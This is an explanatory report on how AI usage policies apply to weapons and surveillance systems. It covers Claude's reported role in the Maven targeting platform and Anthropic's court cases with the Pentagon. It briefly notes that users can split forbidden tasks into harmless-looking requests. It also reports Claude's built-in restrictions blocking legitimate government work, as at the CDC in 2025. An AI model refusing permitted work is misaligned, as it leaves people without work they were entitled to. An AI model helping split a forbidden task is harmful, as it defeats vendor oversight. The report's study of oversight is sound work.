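# AI usage policies on weapons and surveillance when a general model is only a distant component

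## What usage policies forbid, and what makes a model a distant component

AI companies publish usage policies, also called acceptable use policies, that set out what customers may not do with their models. They cover conduct such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. Several also forbid weapons work and surveillance of people without their consent.

The rules are easiest to apply when one person asks a chatbot for something forbidden, such as instructions for a bomb. Military and police systems rarely work that way. They consist of many programs from many suppliers, with people in between, and a general-purpose language model may do just one ordinary job among them. A model is a distant component when it contributes to a weapons or surveillance system through at least one other party, product or human step. The vendor is the company that develops and supplies the model,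 such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An integrator is a company that builds a vendor's model into its own product and sells that product. One example is the American data-analysis firm Palantir, whose customers include armies.

An invented example, the sample pipeline, makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that an army buys a system for choosing targets from an integrator, and that the work runs like this:

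- (a) A programmer at the integrator has a coding assistant write software that joins several databases, such as phone records, vehicle registrations and drone sightings.
- (b) A model summarises field reports for the army's analysts.
- (c) A model proposes courses of action to the staff.
- (d) A model ranks a list of possible targets.
- (e) An officer approves a target.
- (f) Other software, with no language model in it, guides the weapon.

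This is a simple targeting pipeline, the series of steps for collecting data, choosing a target, approving a strike and assessing it afterwards. One general model could do everything from (a) to (d). Few people would call the model a weapon, and the programmer at (a) may not know that the customer is an army. Users can often divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

### How a policy binds customers, and where it stops

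Developers make a usage policy part of a contract by writing it into their terms of service or a model's licence, as Klyman explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in April 2024. A customer who breaks the policy breaches that contract, and the usual penalty is loss of access. The penalties in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) range from a warning to throttled service to termination.

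Klyman separates the usage policy, which governs the user, from what he calls a model behaviour policy, which governs the model through refusal training and filters. Anthropic notes that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user has broken the usage policy. A model can also answer a request that the usage policy forbids, because the prohibition depends on a purpose that the request may not mention.

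Anthropic's rules apply to anyone who submits inputs to its services, including customers who reach its model Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of products that include Claude. In the sample pipeline, the programmer at (a) and an analyst who queries the summariser at (b) are both users. The definition does not clearly cover the officer at (e), whose decision matters most, if that officer only reads a printed list and submits no input.

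The army's contract is with the integrator and quite possibly not with the vendor. The vendor can cut off the integrator's account, but only after learning of the breach, and doing so also penalises all the integrator's other customers.

Cloud providers that host other companies' models add another party between the developer and the user. Klyman found that developers' public policies often leave unclear how their rules carry over to these hosts and whether the hosts must enforce them. Hosts also have their own acceptable use policies, which do not exactly match the developers', and he questioned whether a host would have the expertise to enforce a developer's stricter rules.

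Cloud and data platforms apply usage policies to their customers in different ways. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from many developers, makes customers accept a separate licence for each model, and Klyman found that these licences often refer to the developer's policy. Databricks, a data platform, has reproduced OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. OpenAI changed its text in November 2026, so a customer who relies on the older copy is following older rules. Google checks its cloud customers' use against its general prohibited-use policy, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025).

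OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require a platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval beforehand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) pointed out that an application that uses a model to power its own features does not need approval on that ground alone, although the rest of the policy still applies to it. The integrator in the sample pipeline would still need approval because OpenAI separately requires it for any national security purpose, but that safeguard depends on somebody telling OpenAI what the product is for.

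### The current wording

The table sets out the general rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (in force since 12 November 2026), OpenAI's policy of the same month, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified in December 2024).

| Vendor | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No developing, designing, producing, modifying or testing of weapons; no developing or operating of software or components for them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | No tracking or targeting of a person without consent, whether live or in stored data; no building or improving of tools for it | Tailored contracts for certain government customers |
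| OpenAI | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling through private data; no facial recognition databases without consent; no live remote biometric identification in public | Case-by-case approval; national security, police and intelligence work always needs it |
| Google | No mention of weapons; no content that facilitates violence | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Possible where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm |

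Meta and Microsoft are harder to compare. In 2024 Klyman counted Meta among six developers that explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, but not among the five that restricted surveillance. Meta's rules come with the licence for its downloadable Llama models, and Klyman considered strict enforcement nearly impossible once a model runs on someone else's machine. He treats Microsoft as a distributor because its Azure cloud hosts other developers' models, so the mismatch between a host's rules and a developer's applies to it.

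How far each rule reaches depends on its verbs. "Develop" and "design" refer to making a weapon, so they cover an engineer who has a model draft a guidance system but not an analyst who uses a finished one. Anthropic's policy also includes "operate" and the phrase "software or components", which together cover step (d), since software that ranks targets is software for targeting. Step (a) is harder to classify because code that joins databases becomes a component for targeting only if someone intends it for that purpose, and Anthropic's clause has no test of what the user knew about that purpose.

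Anthropic uses broader verbs elsewhere than in its weapons clause. It forbids users to "contribute to" infrastructure for deceptive campaigns and to "support" systems that infer people's emotions. A ban on contributing to weapons would plausibly cover (a), (b) and (c), but a ban that uses "develop" and "operate" probably does not cover the summaries at (b). Other clauses may cover some of what the weapons clause leaves out. Anthropic lists "battlefield management" among its forbidden forms of surveillance, and it bans users from facilitating any act of violence, though it is unclear from the text whether a lawful military strike counts as one.

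The broadest noun in OpenAI's general policy is "use". Choosing what to fire at is arguably part of using a weapon, so the ban would cover (d) and perhaps (c). The company's agreement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses a narrower verb. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, one of which is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to "direct autonomous weapons systems". The company repeated the phrase in July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. In the sample pipeline, an officer approves every target and other software steers the weapon, so on a plain reading the model directs nothing and none of (a) to (d) would cross that red line.

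Google forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates violence. "Facilitates" is broad, but the rule is about content, so it fits a chatbot asked for incitement better than a program that sorts records. A ranked list is a kind of content, but the policy leaves open whether the list facilitates violence when an army acts on it.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI's policy once banned "military and warfare" use. The company removed those words in January 2024, and its changelog describes the 10 January revision only as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reproduces a spokesperson's explanation that some national security work fitted the company's mission, but the old wording left unclear whether such work was allowed. The spokesperson's example was security tools for open-source software,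 which OpenAI was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The bans on developing weapons and harming people stayed. OpenAI declined to clarify whether the ban on harm covered all military use outside weapons development. The current policy prohibits use for national security purposes only "without our review and approval", so a requirement for OpenAI's permission has replaced the ban on the whole sector.

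Google changed a different kind of document, its AI principles, which were promises about the company's own conduct. In 2024, Google's *Explore our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service and AI Principles* still described them as naming areas of application that the company would not pursue. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* records that one of these areas was weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google withdrew the pledge in February 2025.

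Dropping the pledge removed a real limit on purpose-built weapons, but for distant components the pledge was weaker than its reputation suggested. A general model's principal purpose is not injury, and the word "directly" would have given Google room to argue that steps (a) to (c) fell outside the pledge. The pledge also did not bind customers. Google's customer policy did not name weapons while the pledge was in force, and *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company's note on the December 2024 revision, describes a simplification with no new rules and no change in enforcement.

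Anthropic's weapons policy has become more detailed. The earlier clause, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in April, covered systems designed to cause harm or loss of life, and the "weaponization and delivery processes" for deploying weapons. The November text adds the explicit language on software, components and armed drones. In *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic presented most of the revision as clarification of existing rules, informed by misuse it had observed in weapons development and surveillance over the past year. The company had found several attempts to build weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Verge. In those cases, users asked the model for work that was recognisably related to weapons.

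### What companies disclose about enforcement

Klyman's survey covered the policies of 30 developers and is now a historical baseline, since several of the policies have changed. Its most often quoted figures come from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored how much information developers disclose and covered only ten leading companies. Three of the ten disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Klyman reported little or no information on enforcement by the other developers, and contrasted this with social media companies, which regularly publish enforcement figures.

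He raised a second problem that bears directly on weapons. A manufacturer that the public policy seems to exclude may negotiate a private contract that allows it to use the model. The manufacturer and the developer then know where the model is in use, while regulators and the public still treat the public policy as complete. Anthropic now acknowledges tailored government contracts in its policy, and OpenAI acknowledges its exceptions, but neither company's policy lists the customers who have them.

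More recent evidence suggests modest improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their monitoring in general terms, and Google explains on a help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it combines automated systems with human review. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that follows industry practice, published the closest recent equivalent to the old count. It rated progress in 2025–2026 on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations as "moderate" among the leaders and "limited" among the rest. Its review covered 13 providers and more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Because the review rated progress instead of counting companies, it does not show how much the earlier figure of 3 in 10 has changed.

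Developers still disclose little about who uses their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks them for the five enterprises that use their model most and for their five largest government contracts. Summarising the results, Stanford University (2025) called the entire industry "systemically opaque" about how people use models. Even full answers would leave much out, because listing an integrator as one of the enterprises does not reveal the integrator's own customers.

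### Four measures of distance

A model can be "close to" or "far from" a weapon on at least four scales, though people speak as if there were only one. The same model can be close on one scale and far on another.

The most obvious factor is the number of steps between the model's output and the harm. There are two at (d), approval and guidance, and five at (a). The count means little by itself because it depends on how finely one divides the process, but a step at which a person really decides something is different from one that passes data along. Anthropic relies on this difference in its rules for physical equipment. Its requirements for human control apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval, and they exclude plans, code or waypoints that a qualified person reviews first. The weapons ban has no such exclusion, so a target list still counts as targeting after an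 officer has reviewed it.

The number of parties between the vendor and the user is a separate measure. If the army buys the summariser at (b) from the vendor, there are none; if it buys through an integrator that rents the model from a cloud host, there are two. This measure is the one most closely tied to visibility, meaning what the vendor can observe of how its model is used after delivery. A vendor can itself run a system in which the model is one step from a strike, and know the purpose fully. If the model is five steps away and behind two companies, the vendor may see only requests for database code from a business account, or nothing at all.

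Another factor is how specific the contribution is to the harmful use. A hospital could use the code at (a) just as well, and a relief agency could use summaries of field reports. But a ranked list of people or buildings to strike has hardly any other use, so a vendor who learns of one needs little further context to judge the use.

The last measure is how easily the user could replace the contribution. Vendors can fairly argue that if a dozen other models can summarise the reports, one company's refusal delays the army by an afternoon and saves nobody. That argument concerns the effect of refusing, and it does not show that the vendor took no part. Every vendor in a competitive market can also make it, so a rule that excused replaceable contributions would excuse nearly all of them. Replaceability also changes over time. A model that is clearly the best at a task, or the only one an army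 has approved for its secure network, may be hard to replace one year and easy the next.

The measures give different results in the sample pipeline. Step (d) is close to the strike and highly specific, but a scoring formula in a spreadsheet might do the same job. Although step (a) is remote and generic, there may be no list to rank without the joined databases. A policy that applies only to the steps nearest the weapon can miss the contribution the system depends on most.

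### Four ways to draw the line

Rules on weapons and surveillance, in AI policies and in trade law alike, use four basic tests, often in combination.

An item-based rule restricts a named thing no matter who buys it, as export lists do with certain night-vision equipment. Anyone can inspect the thing and check it against the list. This kind of rule helps little with a general model, because the same model can be used in a targeting pipeline and in a hospital, and the rule would have to restrict both uses or neither.

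Most weapons and surveillance clauses in usage policies are end-use rules, which depend on what the buyer will do. Anthropic states explicitly that its rules concern how people use its products and exclude no industry as such. On that reading, a missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll. An end-use test suits a general-purpose tool, but applying it requires knowing the purpose, and that knowledge tends to be lost with each additional party in the chain.

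End-user rules depend on who the customer is. Anthropic's restrictions on where it offers its services are partly end-user rules. OpenAI's exceptions depend on both the customer and the purpose, since an approval covers one partner and one use under stated conditions. Terms tailored to governments also start from the customer, including those in which Anthropic sought to rule out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Checking a customer is easier than checking a purpose, provided the customer is the real user and not an integrator buying for someone else.

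A rule by share of content treats a finished product as controlled once the controlled parts inside it pass some threshold, usually a percentage of its value. American export law applies such a rule to foreign products with US parts. (Klyman's "content-based" restrictions are different, as they ban kinds of text or images.) No vendor in the table uses such a test, and the model's contribution seems hard to price. The vendor's fee for a few thousand summaries at (b) is tiny compared with the cost of the weapon at (f), so the language model's share of the pipeline's value is close to zero, even if the officer chose that target because of its summary.

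## Claude inside the Maven targeting system

The US military's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, works much like the sample pipeline. Palantir is the integrator, and from late 2024 the general model inside the system was Anthropic's Claude. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Published accounts differ on how much of that work Claude did, and the Pentagon has not explained Claude's role.

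### From detection to strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, at first to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a detailed public account of the result. It distinguishes the programme, which also produces detection software, from the Maven Smart System, the platform that people use. Most reporting calls the platform simply "Maven".

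Maven combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and shows them on one map with the positions of friendly forces. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since.

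In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, software finds a possible target in a video feed and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the target, and Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

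The platform grew from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), which reported on a Pentagon conference talk.

### The layers behind the map

Claude was one layer of Maven, and most of the others are older.

| Layer | What it does | Before Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision detectors | Find and label objects in images and video | Yes, the original purpose of Project Maven |
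| Palantir's platform | Joins the data, draws the map, ranks strike options, passes on orders | Yes |
| Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) | Contains the tools that send questions, documents and detections to a language model | Yes, with other models |
| Language model | Returns summaries, answers and suggested plans | Claude from late 2024; OpenAI's and xAI's models by September 2026 |

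CSIS describes several AIP tools, drawing on Palantir's unpublished documentation. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who cannot program build functions that call a language model. This last tool makes it harder to say simply what Claude did, because a military unit could presumably build a function for scoring targets without Palantir or Anthropic writing any of it.

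Claude may also have contributed at an earlier stage, like the database code at step (a) of the sample pipeline. CSIS considers it possible that the government used Claude to write or test Maven's own software, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. The evidence is thin. A Pentagon official praised Claude's coding in March 2026, and the description of Maven Logic is consistent with this use.

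Figures about Maven do not necessarily reflect Claude's contribution. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a famously efficient Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats this comparison. But Palantir did not announce that it would bring Claude to classified networks until November 2024, so Claude is unlikely to explain the smaller staff.

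An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats this estimate without any measurements to support it. It is also unclear whether "faster" means less time per target or more targets per day.

Errors in the detections also carry over to any model that works from them. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather. These figures are two years old, and the detectors may well have improved.

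### The six steps of targeting

Armies chose targets by a set process long before Maven, and the software speeds up parts of it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* divides this process into six steps, following Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. It does not specify which steps involve Claude, so the notes on language models below draw on other accounts.

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario. Nothing here requires a language model.
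2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Detectors contribute here. So can a language model, by summarising documents and looking for patterns across thousands of detections.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available. Maven has a recommendation algorithm for strike options, and nothing in CSIS's description of it suggests a language model.
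4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be. The Guardian reported, as The Decoder relays, that Palantir's system uses "automated reasoning" to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. That could mean a language model or a much older kind of program.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan. A language model can help by proposing courses of action.
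6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units. Maven can carry the order, but the published accounts give a language model no clear part in it.

The notes on steps 2 and 5 are based mainly on the account of Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency. He told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time. These are steps (b) and (c) of the sample pipeline. It is unclear whether Claude also ranked the targets, which is step (d).

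### What Claude did

Early in the war, the Washington Post reported that "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Reece (2026) quotes the passage on his blog, including its attribution to two people. A week later, the corresponding sentence in the Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) credits "Maven" alone. In the next sentence, two people familiar with the pairing of Maven and Claude say that it has sped up the campaign.

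Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also attributes the target lists to the combined system. He writes that commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, he says, it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. He gives no source for this description.

Defense One takes nearly the opposite view. It calls Claude an add-on because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and because AIP offered other models before Claude reached the classified networks. Citing Joshi, it also says that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and models, which would make Claude a sophisticated interface.

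Other descriptions are closer to Defense One's. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that models such as Claude quickly scan and summarise documents for Maven, and that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) describes Claude's role as analysing intelligence data.

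Neither side's evidence is strong. The Post's sources are anonymous but apparently close to the operation, and they describe two products together, so their account would be accurate even if an older Palantir algorithm did all the ranking. Defense One makes a specific claim about Claude, but it depends on one journalist's understanding of a classified system. Retelling has added confusion. For example, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which seems to merge the "hundreds" that the Post said Maven suggested with the 1,000 that the military struck.

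The accounts may also be compatible. Suppose an analyst types a request for the most important air defence sites in a province. Claude turns the request into a database query, a conventional algorithm scores the results, and Claude writes up the list. The analyst would say Claude suggested targets, while an engineer would say it connected two modules. Even in the engineer's version, Claude is operating targeting software, which Anthropic's current public weapons clause forbids unless a tailored government contract allows it.

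Logs would settle most of this if they showed what the AIP tools sent to Claude during the planning for Iran, what came back, and whether any of it changed a target's place on the list. The ranking function's code would show whether it calls a language model at all. A simpler test would be to run the same planning task with the language model switched off and compare the lists. Only the military and Palantir could make these checks. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post, and in early March George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude.

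After its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that this had happened "months ago". According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. So Claude was replaceable, though not quickly, since Michael had also said that fitting another model into classified systems takes a lot of work. The change provides little evidence about who ranked the targets, because the new models may have taken over whatever Claude did.

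### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. By late October the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry, so most of what is known about the cause comes from leaks.

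According to all the leaks, the central error was old data. The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall or fence separated it from the base by 2016, but American records still listed the site as military. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the database of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff who updated the entries.

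An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems did not share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

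Accounts of the software's role have changed over time. In March a former senior defence official told the Post not to assume that the strike involved Maven or generative AI, since he would have expected the site to be on an older list already. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple internet search turned up the school. By October, people involved in the internal review had given Bloomberg a different account, according to EconoTimes. They said that Maven had taken in the faulty record and recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

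These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. People left a false entry in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. None of the accounts traces the error to Claude. If Claude helped rank the targets, it would have worked from a record that described a school as a military facility. A language model with access to the 2019 note or the open internet might have noticed the contradiction, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked Claude to check.

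### Human approval at speed

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) defines as weapons that can identify and fire on targets without human input. Maven does not meet that definition because officers nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves them. Even if the strongest version of the Post's report is right and Claude suggested, located and ranked the targets, the ban would not apply, because a person still approved each one.

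It is less clear how firmly the Pentagon's own rules require a person to be involved. Defense One writes that policy requires humans to select all targets. The Brennan Center notes that the directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit weapons that fire without human involvement. The directive asks senior officials to check that a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and broad human input into where and how the military uses the weapon may be enough to meet that standard.

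Critics argue that speed can make approval worthless. An approving officer can protect civilians only by spotting bad targets, which takes time and information from outside the recommendation. If software multiplies the recommendations but the number of reviewers doesn't grow, each target gets less scrutiny. Reviewers then rely on the machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, similarly argues that when people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions.

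The pace in Iran gives the argument some force. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Those averages exaggerate the haste because many officers work in parallel, and because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, so somebody had examined much of the first day's list long before the war. But an early review is little help if nobody has time to repeat it, and the school was probably one of those older targets. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that such targets may not have had updated vetting because the campaign was so fast and so large.

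Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, replied for the Pentagon on 11 March. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, adding that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". His reply addresses the claim that machines make the decisions, which is not quite what critics allege. He did not say how long an officer spends on each target or how often officers reject a recommendation.

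Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, offers a better defence. Before such software, he said, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If Maven gathers the data, people could in principle study each target for longer and still work faster overall. Whether they do depends on how commanders use the saved time, and in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets. Evidence that the software makes strikes safer is also lacking. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia, years before Claude, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

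The contractual ban on autonomous weapons makes no distinction between an officer who spends an hour on a target, checks recent images and sometimes refuses, and one who clicks through a list. Even if Anthropic had known about the second officer, it could not have objected under that clause.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That might well have caught the wall in Minab, but it also means that officers may increasingly rely on one AI system's output to check another's recommendations.

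## Anthropic's two restrictions and the court cases over them

Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for most military work but kept two restrictions, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. When the company refused to drop them, the government ended its dealings with Anthropic, which sued in two courts. The court records are the best public evidence of what a vendor can see and control once its model is inside a military system.

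### The government terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), the partners had accepted a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one by January 2026. The policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it never permitted the two forbidden uses.

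Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon different reasons for the two restrictions. He said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

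These restrictions cover very little of the sample pipeline. The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In it, Judge Gregory Katsas quotes a description of autonomous use from the case file, in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the criteria for attack are met, and launches the strike. Like Claude's work in Maven, steps (a) to (d) fall outside that description because an officer approves each target. Joining phone records at (a) would break the surveillance rule only if it resulted in mass surveillance of Americans.

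### What remained of the safeguards

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to follow its usage policy.

Training still shapes how Claude Gov behaves, but a limited monitor replaces the live safeguards. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The system's records could therefore contain signs that someone broke Anthropic's rule without the company ever learning of them.

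The two restrictions therefore depended only on the usage policy, which Lin found was "a purely contractual limit" for the Pentagon's work. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see directly how the Pentagon used the model, or read the Pentagon's prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers would test before approving.

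These findings rest on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives. The company had an interest in making them, because the government accused it of having too much power over military software and its best defence was to show that it could not enforce its own rule. The government had strong reason to rebut the statements but offered no evidence against them. At the D.C. Circuit, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that Anthropic "has the technical capability to intervene", Law&Crime reported. In its final briefs in California, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model during an operation.

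### From a contract term to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services, instructing officials in a memo on AI strategy to include "any lawful use" language. Under that language, the law is the only limit on how the department uses a model, and the vendor's opinion of what the model is fit for has no contractual force.

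A question from an Anthropic executive worsened relations. On 3 January American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the case file said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's part in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the raid or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use of its technology, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

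Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on it.

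Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

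The formal designations, dated 3 March, were issued under two different laws. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because Congress had assigned review under the newer law to the D.C. Circuit.

| | First designation | Second designation |
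|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement provision | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
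| Ruling | Lin set it aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the government had wrongly denied it a hearing before the designation. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor.

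Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the broader wording of the 2018 law. They read the law to mean that a vendor can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes their statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

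The D.C. Circuit majority also gave weight to past refusals, saying that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is good evidence that training can interfere with legitimate government work, but it offers little evidence that Anthropic would deliberately allow this.

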